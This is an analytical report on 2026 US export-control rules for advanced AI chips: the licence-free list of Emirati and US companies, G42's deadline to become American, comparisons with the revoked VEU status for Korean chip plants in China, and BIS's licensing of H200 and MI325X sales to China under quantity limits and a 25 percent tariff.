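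The EAR also require exporters to keep export records for five years, whether or not a shipment needed a licence. Exporters using STA must exchange written statements with the recipient and meet the exception's other conditions, so a thermal camera that Amazon receives under STA comes with more formal conditions than a delivery of H200s. The July rule doesn't include the quantity limit or the security and reporting duties that the US Commerce Department attached to G42's 2025 licence, although G42 may still have accepted similar obligations in private agreements.

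Some military goods fall outside the EAR. Steptoe notes that the State Department had not eased its separate rules on arms exports, which also cover many space-related goods.

### Four transactions under the rule

If Core42 orders 10,000 H200s to develop its own AI models, it is both the ultimate consignee and the end user, so the supplier can ship without a licence once it has made the Part 744 checks. The supplier does not need to ask BIS how many chips Core42 already has. But if Core42 placed the order in January 2027 for delivery in May, the delivery would need a licence unless BIS had extended Core42's approval. If Core42 later sold some of the servers to an unlisted Emirati company, that sale would also need a licence.

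Core42 is a cloud company, so it will probably rent out some of its computing power. If it rents 1,000 of the chips to an unlisted Emirati bank, the exemption depends on whether the bank is an "end user". Latham & Watkins emphasises that every end user must be on the list, as do Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but neither discusses cloud customers.

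The bank probably does not count as an end user. The EAR definition requires an end user to both receive and use the chips, and the bank only uses them. BIS had also long treated the sale of computing capacity as a service rather than an export. If every renter were an end user, Core42 and Amazon would lose the exemption as soon as they took on an ordinary customer, which would make little sense on a list made up largely of cloud companies.

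The November rule leaves some doubt. When BIS applied the headquarters rule to Chinese companies that rent most of a data centre, it called such a customer a "remote end user". But the headquarters rule is a different provision, and BIS treated these customers as an addition to ordinary end users. That supports the narrower meaning of "end user", though BIS could argue otherwise if the bank rented most of a site. If the bank bought the servers and paid Core42 only to house them, the supplier would clearly need a licence, because the bank would be receiving the chips. In doubtful cases, the supplier could ask BIS or apply for a licence with the presumption of approval.

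Suppose that an unlisted Emirati cloud company wants to buy the 10,000 chips itself. The country's place in A:5 does not help, and neither would ownership by the Emirati state. Its supplier can apply for a licence. BIS should presume approval, but it can limit the quantity and attach conditions. If the company expects to order repeatedly, it can also ask for a place on the list. Even if Core42 took delivery and handed the servers over, the cloud company would still be an end user, and a supplier that knew of the plan would be shipping without a required licence.

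In the last case, a listed American company rents chips in its Abu Dhabi data centre to a Chinese app developer, its only customer from China. A tenant using 500 H200s has access to about 7.9 million TPP, below the November threshold of 12 million. At 1,000 chips the total is about 15.8 million, and the exemption is no longer enough. The supplier then needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement before shipping, and the data centre needs one if the renting starts later. For arrangements that already existed when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the 90-day deadline to obtain a licence is 17 February 2027.

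If the 500 chips made up more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS would regard the export as made for the Chinese tenant, and the supplier would need a licence even below the threshold. Katten also warns that the rule covers indirect customers, so chips that an Emirati software company rents to train a model for a Chinese client count towards the 12 million TPP.

### Becoming "U.S. companies" by April 2027

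The approvals for G42 and Core42 last 270 days from the date of the rule, until 6 April 2027. Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, and Morgan Lewis at one point adds the 270 days a second time, but the regulation is clear on the date. The condition attached to it is unclear because the Federal Register contains two versions. In the preamble, BIS wrote that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply through the advisory-opinion procedure to keep their status. A note in the regulation provides that the approvals expire automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention nationality.

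Read alone, the note would end G42's approval on 6 April unless BIS published a notice, even if American investors had bought the whole company. It would also allow BIS to extend the approval if G42 were still Emirati. The demand that the companies become American therefore expresses what BIS wants, but the binding text leaves the decision to BIS.

BIS has not defined "U.S. companies". EnterpriseAM found that American export-control specialists had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. G42 might satisfy it by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority of its shares to an American company, or placing its sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. For the eight companies on the same list, BIS used the more familiar term "U.S.-headquartered". If BIS applied its test for Chinese companies, a new head office in Texas would not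 be enough while an Emirati parent still controlled the company.

On 15 July, soon after the rule appeared, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg reported in September on exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, but did not name a buyer.

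American ownership would weaken G42's appeal to customers. The company sells "sovereign AI", promising governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa that they will keep legal control over what they run on its computers. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that business's central claim. But if G42 had an American headquarters and parent, it could build data centres in Malaysia or Thailand without a chip licence, under the November exclusion for American companies.

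EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the condition. Washington may want a chance to withdraw if technology reaches China, something to trade in its wider dealings with the Emirates, or a stake in G42 like the one it has taken in Intel. A chance to withdraw would explain the expiry date, but BIS could have had that without asking for a change of nationality. American owners might make G42 easier for investigators and courts to reach, which would be a security reason for the demand, though BIS did not give it. Hdeel Abdelhady, a Washington export-control lawyer, said outsiders do not know how the agreements between the two countries are linked.

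The deadline is less of a threat than it was in July because of the presumption of approval. If the approvals lapse, G42 and Core42 become unlisted Emirati companies, and their suppliers can apply for licences, which BIS should presume it will grant. G42 may also have unused quantities under its 2025 licence. Under the regulation, a lapse ends the companies' authority to receive chips, so they could apparently keep using those already installed. But they could no longer order any quantity at short notice, and BIS could again cap their purchases and require reports.

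Lawyers describing the Emirates' position at the end of November 2026 reported no extension. If G42 applies instead of changing owners, it would have to do so by 2 March 2027 for an answer to be due before the approvals expire, and earlier to leave BIS time to publish the result.

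## What changes when named companies need no licence

G42's November 2025 approval came with a quantity limit and with security and reporting duties. Since July 2026, suppliers have been able to send the company any number of chips without applying for a licence, at least until April 2027. The exemption ends the delays that companies had complained about, along with several things officials did with applications besides approving them.

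### Judging the company instead of the order

When exports need a licence, BIS reviews the chips, the buyer and the stated use in each application, whereas a list of named companies lets it judge a company once and accept the orders that follow. A tenth order for the same Abu Dhabi data centre raises few new questions, so officials who stop reading such applications can spend more time on buyers they know nothing about.

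Companies also gain certainty, as Communicate Online's *US export policy shift opens new chapter for UAE's AI ambitions* emphasises. A developer has to commit land, power and borrowed money long before chips arrive. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the July rule, concedes that licence approvals moved slowly and that infighting among officials held up exports. It estimates that connecting a 100 MW data centre in the Emirates took about 22 months before the war. G42 waited six months between the May 2025 framework and its first approval, which is more than a quarter of those 22 months.

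The Edge Singapore quotes Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, who welcomed a policy that keeps "those who support our values" inside the American technology ecosystem. Cerebras has long supplied G42, so it gains from the exemption.

Exempting named companies is difficult because companies change. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers in late 2023 and may have new owners by 2027. If BIS misjudges an exempt company, the mistake affects every order until someone notices, whereas a mistake on a licence application affects one shipment.

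Older designs limited that damage. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes the validated end-user programme, in which a committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approved a named site for specified goods. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given each trusted foreign company a computing allowance. The Emirati list, however, approves G42 for any quantity of all advanced AI chips, apparently at any Emirati address.

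### Checking after delivery

BIS no longer has a routine chance to stop a suspicious shipment to a listed company. It has to find misuse after the chips arrive, when it can investigate and punish the misuse but can't easily get the chips back.

Later checks have one advantage over licence applications, which rely on buyers to describe their plans honestly. An inspector in Abu Dhabi can count the servers and ask who is renting them. G42 and the large American companies will keep most of their chips in a few big sites, which are easier to inspect than those of hundreds of small buyers. The export control officer BIS already stations in the Emirates could do some of these inspections.

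The July rule did not schedule inspections or require listed companies to admit inspectors. BIS can demand information from an American parent company fairly easily. Getting information from G42 depends more on Emirati cooperation and on Microsoft, which has a seat on G42's board and a security contract with the company. Microsoft would lose money if G42 lost its chips, so it has reason both to prevent misuse and to keep quiet about misuse that has already happened.

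Just Security warned in July that the exemption removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because BIS had imposed those limits through licences. The November rule restored some of those limits, including for named companies, but a data centre can usually still rent to Chinese customers below the rule's threshold without asking BIS.

### Losing the data, the conditions and the quantities

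BIS learns from a licence application what a company wants, how much and for whom before anything ships. Without one, BIS has to reconstruct this from records that exporters keep for five years, and it has to know which exporter to ask. According to the Federal Register, companies using the STA exception must still file their shipments in the Automated Export System, the government's database of exports. STA does not cover the AI chips themselves. The database records goods leaving the United States, so it would probably miss chips that go from a Taiwanese factory to an Asian server plant and on to the Gulf. Nvidia's sales records might be the best substitute, if BIS asked for them.

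BIS's paperwork estimates understate what companies gain from an exemption. When BIS withdrew validated end-user status from three chip plants in China, it expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year, compared with the 50 that the July rule would save. Preparing all 1,000 would take only 495 hours, which is very little for companies of this size. They care more about avoiding delays, licence conditions and the risk of refusal.

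Quantity matters most for a government that wants to keep a lead in computing power. By Just Security's estimate, the 35,000 chips in the 2025 licence would fill a 100 MW data centre. The 1 GW first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 350,000, ten times as many. With licences for 35,000 chips at a time, BIS could have paused after any batch to check where the chips had gone.

Private agreements can replace some licence conditions, but a company that breaks a contract answers only to the other party, whereas one that breaks a licence condition violates the EAR. Officials can also learn about a buyer from licence conditions, for example when it cannot supply a monthly list of customers.

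Exempting named companies from licences would matter little to a regulator that mainly wants other countries to use American hardware, but a regulator that wants to see who trains large models would lose a lot of information. It could recover some of that information by requiring monthly reports from the exempt companies, as BIS did in November for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries.

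### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether an exemption leads to more misuse depends on whether the listed companies are trustworthy enough to make up for the weaker checks. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

Chips misused = quantity × chance of misuse × share of misuse not caught

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that companies order 100,000 chips under licences, that 2 percent would go to a forbidden buyer or use if nobody intervened, and that officials catch half of those cases:

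100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,000 chips misused

Now suppose that BIS exempts the same companies and catches only 20 percent. With no change in behaviour, the total rises to 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 1,600. To bring it back to 1,000, the chance of misuse has to fall to:

1,000 ÷ (100,000 × 0.8) = 1.25 percent

The listed companies therefore have to be 37.5% less likely to misuse a chip than the licensed buyers were. If they bought more chips, as companies with no cap probably would, they would have to be even less likely to misuse each one.

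| Share of misuse caught | Highest chance of misuse that keeps the total at 1,000, for 100,000 chips | The same, for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 percent | 0.63 percent |
| 35 percent | 1.54 percent | 0.77 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 60 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.25 percent |

Several things could lower the chance of misuse. BIS can choose companies with large legitimate businesses, which would risk far more than they could earn by smuggling. Such companies also buy directly from manufacturers, so fewer resellers handle the chips. BIS could also catch more than 20 percent of misuse, or even more than half, if it moved staff from reading applications to inspecting data centres.

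Misuse could also become more likely, because buyers who cannot get chips elsewhere will look for a listed company to supply them. South Korea's chip industry offers an example involving a related privilege, a fast track that chipmakers had used to process foreign designers' orders quickly through approved packaging companies. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper, the November rule sharply narrowed this fast track to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. This could happen even if the approved packager was honest, because the customer could lie to it.

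The formula also leaves out time. Officials who catch misuse before delivery prevent all of it, but if they find it six months after delivery, the chips have already been misused for six months. Over a first year, the licensing example gives 1,000 chips × 12 months = 12,000 chip-months of misuse. Under the exemption, 1,600 chips go uncaught and 400 are caught after six months, which gives (1,600 × 12) + (400 × 6) = 21,600 chip-months. For the exemption to match licensing, the chance of misuse would have to fall to about 1.1 percent.

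A short list of very large buyers also makes it more likely that misuse, if it happens, will involve many chips at once. If 2 percent of 50,000 chips leak in small batches, 1,000 chips end up scattered among many users. A 2 percent chance that a single listed company hands over all 50,000 gives the same loss on average, but the bad outcome is a cluster large enough to train a very capable model. A government that wants to deny China frontier AI should fear the second case much more.

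### The threat of removal

A licensing agency can punish a company in small steps, by refusing one order, reducing the next or adding a condition. Removing a company from the list of exempt companies is much harsher. A company with billions of dollars in half-built data centres has good reason not to risk that for the profit on some smuggled servers. But officials may hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty for a modest breach, particularly on a military partner's leading company, and a company that expects them to hesitate has less to fear. The end date on G42's approval reduces this problem, because BIS can end the privilege by letting it expire.

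BIS recently withdrew validated end-user status for American chipmaking equipment going to plants in China. That status worked in much the same way as the Emirati list.

| | Chip plants in China | Emirati list |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approved | Named plants, for specified goods | Companies and government agencies, for all advanced AI chips |
| Who decides | A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser |
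| End date | None, until BIS withdrew the status | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42, none for the others |
| After the status ends | Yearly licences to keep plants running, none to expand or upgrade | Individual licences, with a presumption of approval |

In 2023 the Biden administration expanded validated end-user (VEU) status so that South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix could bring most American equipment into their Chinese plants without licences. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this exemption on 31 December. It named three plants, one of them listed under Intel's name although SK Hynix had bought it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* adds that TSMC said its plant in Nanjing would also lose the status on 31 December.

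BIS ended the exemption to be fair to American companies, which had no such privilege in China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", and in it Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to close others that put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS said it would license equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them.

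In the last days of the exemption for Samsung and SK Hynix, The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that officials had granted each company a licence for 2026. The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) explains that the new licences limit quantities and last a year. In November 2026 SK Hynix was still negotiating its licences for 2027.

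#### What the withdrawal shows about credibility

The US government ended a privilege with four months' notice, even though the companies that held it were from a close ally. So the threat to take G42 off its list is believable, at least in principle.

The episode is weaker evidence that the threat of removal makes companies behave well. BIS's announcement accused none of the plants of misusing equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix lost their status because a new administration disliked the policy, so good conduct did not protect them. The threat deters misuse only if a company believes that it can stay on the list by behaving well. After 2025, a listed company might reasonably conclude that its status depends on which administration is in office.

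A company that expects to lose its privilege has a reason to buy early. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027 as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Since BIS will not license American tools for upgrades, they presumably use equipment from other countries or tools they already own. G42 has the same reason to order as many chips as it can before April 2027, which would raise the quantity in the formula while BIS is deciding whether to trust it.

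#### Dependence in both directions

SK Hynix could not easily leave China. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of the company's DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, was made at one plant in Wuxi. About a fifth of its capacity for NAND, which stores data, was in Dalian. Replacing the Dalian capacity elsewhere could cost $10–20 billion and take several years. The plants depend on equipment from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

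Washington could not easily cut the plants off, because American companies buy their memory. SK Hynix is also a leading supplier of the memory that sits beside the processor in advanced AI chips. BIS chose to freeze the plants at their existing technology, a limit it could enforce without creating a shortage.

The companies then tried to use planned investment in the United States as leverage. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND factories in New York, partly funded by revenue from an expanded Dalian plant. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026. Kessler refused to allow more American tools for upgrades or expansion, although his department never formally denied a licence to equip an empty area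 of the Dalian plant. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said that nothing would happen without "a green light from the White House".

On 4 December state officials announced that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. According to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*, the licences had still not arrived. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration, but a weaker market for NAND memory also contributed and a federal tax credit was about to expire, so the plan might have failed even with the licences.

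Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the episode reflects a general problem, in which Washington burdens the companies whose investment it wants. The same tension could arise with the Emirates, whose investment pledge is far larger. Kessler refused SK Hynix in the Dalian case, but he may treat G42 differently because SK Hynix wanted to put American tools into China and G42 does not.

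Removal would also hurt a data centre more slowly than a chip plant. A plant needs a steady supply of American parts, so a yearly licence gives officials leverage every year. Installed AI chips can run for years without further permission. If BIS ended G42's status, the company would keep its computing power and feel the loss only when it wanted the next generation of chips.

### Advantages over unlisted rivals

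A named cloud company can promise customers a delivery date, while a competitor that is not named has to wait for a licence, which can take 90 days or more, and may face limits on quantity. Customers and lenders will prefer the named company even if its competitor guards its chips equally well. The presumption of approval that BIS adopted in November has narrowed this gap in the Emirates, but companies there that are not named still have to wait for a licence.

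Defenders of listing can argue that the advantage of being listed gives companies a reason to improve their security and record-keeping. That incentive only works if companies know what BIS expects, and BIS has published no standards for the AI-chip approvals. A company that cannot tell how to qualify has more reason to spend money on lobbying than on security.

In August 2025 BIS objected to validated end-user status partly because it gave some companies a privilege that their competitors lacked. Eleven months later BIS created a new privilege for named companies. The two decisions are partly consistent, because the older status gave foreign companies better terms than American ones, while the Emirati list gives its broadest approvals to eight American companies. American companies outside the eight can now make the same objection, as can Emirati companies that are neither G42 nor part of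 the government.

The advantage also affects enforcement, because the government needs the listed companies more as they win more of the market. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the largest American cloud companies, and he doubts that any Congress would fully reverse the policy. He was describing a strength of the partnership, but the same lock-in makes it harder for BIS to remove a large company from the list.

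### Requests from other governments

Just Security predicted in July that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for similar treatment, and that a rule favouring the Emirates over Israel and Saudi Arabia was unlikely to last. Singapore's talks with BIS about trusted access suggest that the demand extends beyond the Middle East.

Saudi Arabia has the clearest reason to complain. It started in the same position as the Emirates but still holds only a licence, which June Park told EnterpriseAM "may be ephemeral" because officials can revoke it for a particular product or user. Emirati officials had cited India's trade privileges to argue for better treatment, and Saudi officials can now cite the Emirates' privileges in the same way.

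BIS could use these requests to get stricter policing of smuggling, by offering a place on a list in return. That would work only if Washington refused governments that don't qualify, including friendly ones. BIS made such refusals harder by putting so much weight on the alliance against Iran when it explained why it rewarded the Emirates. Israel fought in the same war and could make that argument at least as strongly.

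More broadly, Just Security objects that Washington received little in return. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over relations with China or Russia, and said the administration had "handed away" American control over computing power. BIS pointed to the Emirates' promise of matching investment. If other countries also receive licence-free status mainly for money or military support, the offer will no longer persuade governments to tighten chip controls.

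### Placing computing power in the Gulf

A licence also lets officials consider whether too much computing power is going to one exposed place. The listed companies now make that judgement themselves. They have reasons to be careful, since they would lose buildings and customers in a war there, but they do not bear the whole loss if the war destroys chips that the United States could have used elsewhere.

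Iranian strikes hit Amazon's two Emirati sites in March 2026, and a drone landed close to a third site in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on the damage, some of which came from the water used to put out the fires. In April a second cluster of data centres in Bahrain failed, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline, and Just Security reports another missile attack on Amazon's sites there in July.

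In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Cloud companies divide each region into several zones so that one can take over if another fails. This protects against a fire or power cut, which usually affects one place, but an enemy can strike several zones in the same campaign. AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

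Most AWS customers had already moved their work to other regions. A government or bank that runs its own data centre can't do this as easily. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, asked EnterpriseAM, "where do you move your workload?" G42's customers include governments that want control over their own computing, so this problem affects a large part of its business.

Analysts disagree about how much the attacks should affect decisions on chip exports. Soliman compared the Gulf with Ukraine, which has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack. Park called the question of whether exposure to attack should affect access to chips "a valid point of argument and debate", and said that the Iranian strikes had now proved the risk was real. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's Bahrain site because it supplied intelligence to the American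 military. Whether or not that is true, data centres that serve armed forces as well as ordinary businesses give an enemy a reason to attack them.

The war also weakens the commercial case for building data centres in the Emirates. Just Security's model includes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates probably earns less than one in the United States. The insurance figure may be too low. An insurer charging 0.5 percent breaks even only if its losses average no more than 0.5 percent of the insured value a year, which is hard to believe after 2026. Building smaller, better-protected sites would raise the cost further.

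Skilled workers may also leave. Just Security cites a workforce report which found that only about 15 percent of AI specialists in the Emirates studied there, compared with more than half in Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

Location creates legal risks too. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is under Emirati police and courts, which answer to the same state that backs G42. Just Security warns that the American government now has less visibility and legal authority there, which could make it harder to protect a model's weights from theft. Marks pointed out that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The Emirates are considering the reverse arrangement, "digital embassies", in which a state keeps servers in a foreign country under its own laws. Estonia has stored copies of government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonian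 permission to enter. The July rule provides no such protection for American companies' servers in the Emirates.

Investors are still backing data centres in the Middle East. The region has about 1 GW of capacity, with another 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. But much of the planned capacity may never attract tenants. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, had still not signed a lease in September 2026.

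## Selling to China under licence

BIS has no list of exempt companies for China like the one for the Emirates, and until 2025 its default was to refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips there. Since then the United States has let Chinese buyers have particular chips under individual licences, in return for a payment to the US government.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its TPP to about 2,400, so that it fell below the limits BIS set in 2023 and needed no licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed one because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), officials said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The government imposed the same requirement on AMD's comparable MI308. The EAR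 allow BIS to impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, so it did not have to rewrite the control list.

The policy changed within four months. In August the administration agreed to license both chips, and the two companies agreed to hand over a share of their revenue from the sales, widely reported as 15 percent. Some officials interviewed for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) attributed the change to the loss of expert staff, particularly at the National Security Council, rather than to a deliberate change of strategy. They said the loss had left China policy to the president's judgement. One former official compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had almost stopped approving other licences, and tens of thousands of applications were waiting.

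On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, and that AMD could sell its MI325X. The government would receive 25 percent, according to *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*, an analysis by the American law firm Pillsbury. BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026, moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

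### Testing the chip

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The bandwidth limit covers memory speed, which TPP does not measure. A chip running a large language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so slow memory leaves its processor idle.

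| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | BIS's review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, fails both tests. It can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2,250 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 2,250 × 8 = 36,000. The MI325X passes the first test by less than 1 percent, and BIS named it and the H200 as examples, so officials apparently set the limits to fit products that the president had already promised.

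Nvidia could in principle slow down a Blackwell chip until it qualified under the rule, as it did with earlier designs for China. BIS tried to prevent this by limiting the policy, in its summary of the rule, to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The binding text contains no such condition, but its limit on quantity has a similar effect.

### How many chips China may buy

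An exporter must show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP since the chip went on sale. If U is the total for the United States and C the total for China:

C ≤ 0.5 × U

C ÷ (C + U) ≤ 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

China can receive up to a third of the two countries' combined sales. If American customers had bought 2 million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 1 million. Under this limit, Nvidia could not sell China a chip it had never sold in the United States.

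The limit applies to each chip separately, and China's share of all AI computing power would be much smaller than a third. If the American customers also owned 2 million B200s, they would have about 104 billion TPP and the Chinese customers about 16 billion, or 13 percent of the total.

The formula also becomes more restrictive as a chip ages. Once American buyers can get enough of the H200's successors, they stop ordering it, and China's allowance stops growing. To sell more to China, a company would then need American customers for old chips or a change to the rule.

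### Protecting American supply

The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for the United States. Read literally, the second condition is very strict. The H200 and the Blackwell B200 come from closely related production lines at TSMC, so when those lines are full, each batch of H200s for China displaces Blackwell chips that an American company might have bought. A seller could meet this condition more easily with chips already in stock, or when factories have spare capacity.

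Pillsbury notes that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned Commerce a day before the rule took effect that a worldwide shortage of DRAM memory might prevent sellers from meeting the condition. BIS has to judge such claims from data the seller provides. It promised to check the certificates routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate".

### Checking the shipment and the customer

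Before chips leave for China, a laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. The testing catches mislabelled chips but cannot show who will use the chips after export.

BIS relies on the Chinese buyer for information about who will use the chips. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and secures its building, and name any remote users from China and seven other countries. The seller must confirm that no military or weapons user will get the chips or use them over a network. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must also promise not to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This resembles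 the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but it applies to the customer of a single licence. Enforcing the promise inside China would be difficult, because the licensing rule gives American officials no right to inspect the data centre.

The new policy covers only chips that go to China or Macau from the United States, so Chinese companies are more likely to get a licence for chips at home than abroad. BIS would consider an application to sell H200s to a Beijing company case by case, but would presume denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. It would also presume denial if the chips went to Beijing directly from a factory in Taiwan. Treating the subsidiary more strictly would make little sense if the only aim were to keep Chinese companies from gaining computing power. BIS did not explain the difference, although sales inside China are easier to tax and to count against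 the 50 percent limit.

### The 25 percent payment

The requirement to ship from the United States also allows the government to collect its money. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in two narrow performance bands, around the H200 and the MI325X. The tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, startups and most other domestic uses. Pillsbury concludes that in practice it seems to fall on chips bound for China. A Taiwanese-made H200 has to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays the tariff before the chip can go on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the president's order rules out refunds of this tariff.

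Pillsbury points out that companies might avoid the tariff by using temporary import bonds, which allow duty-free entry for goods imported for testing and then re-exported. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 would also avoid the tariff, because it would qualify for case-by-case review but fall into neither tariff band.

The government chose this indirect route after a dispute over whether it could charge for licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, bars any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Critics said the 2025 revenue share broke both rules. One defence is that Nvidia and AMD volunteered the money, but a company that needs the government's permission to sell cannot easily refuse.

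Past cases favour the critics. In United States v. United States Shoe Corp. (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because it depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge based on chip revenue has the same weakness, because officials do no more work on an application for expensive chips than on one for cheap ones.

The tariff is easier to defend because presidents have legal authority to tax imports that threaten national security. A challenger would have to persuade a court that a tariff exempting nearly every chip that stays in the country is really an export tax. The companies that pay it would have the clearest right to sue, but they might lose their licences if they won.

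Even if it is legal, the payment fits poorly with most purposes of the controls. It doesn't make a chip less useful to China's military. It raises the price of American chips, which helps Huawei and works against the aim of keeping Chinese customers on American hardware. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Sales of 100,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each would bring in $625 million. The payment makes most sense to officials who treat access to American chips as something to trade.

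### What BIS approved

BIS's licensing records normally stay confidential, and the public first learned how it had applied the rule in November 2026. BIS must show the records to the leaders of certain congressional committees on request. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Gregory Meeks, describes such a request by two Democrats in December 2025. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of the records.

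According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact number as 879,868. The figure counts chips that BIS authorised between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, so it is the maximum that could be sold under those licences and doesn't show how many were delivered. Some applications may still have been pending, so BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.5 million.

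| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| DiDi | About 99,800 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Nvidia |
| BYD | 4,000 | Nvidia |
| Other buyers | About 358,000 | Various |

The number 75,000 recurs so often that BIS or the sellers were probably working to a limit per buyer and supplier, although the January rule contains none. One allotment of 75,000 H200s comes to 1.19 billion TPP, 1.5 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let all ordinary licence-holders in a country such as Poland buy over three years. In under six months, BIS approved sales to China totalling about 19 times that national cap, counting the 225,000 AMD chips in the table as MI325Xs and all the others as H200s.

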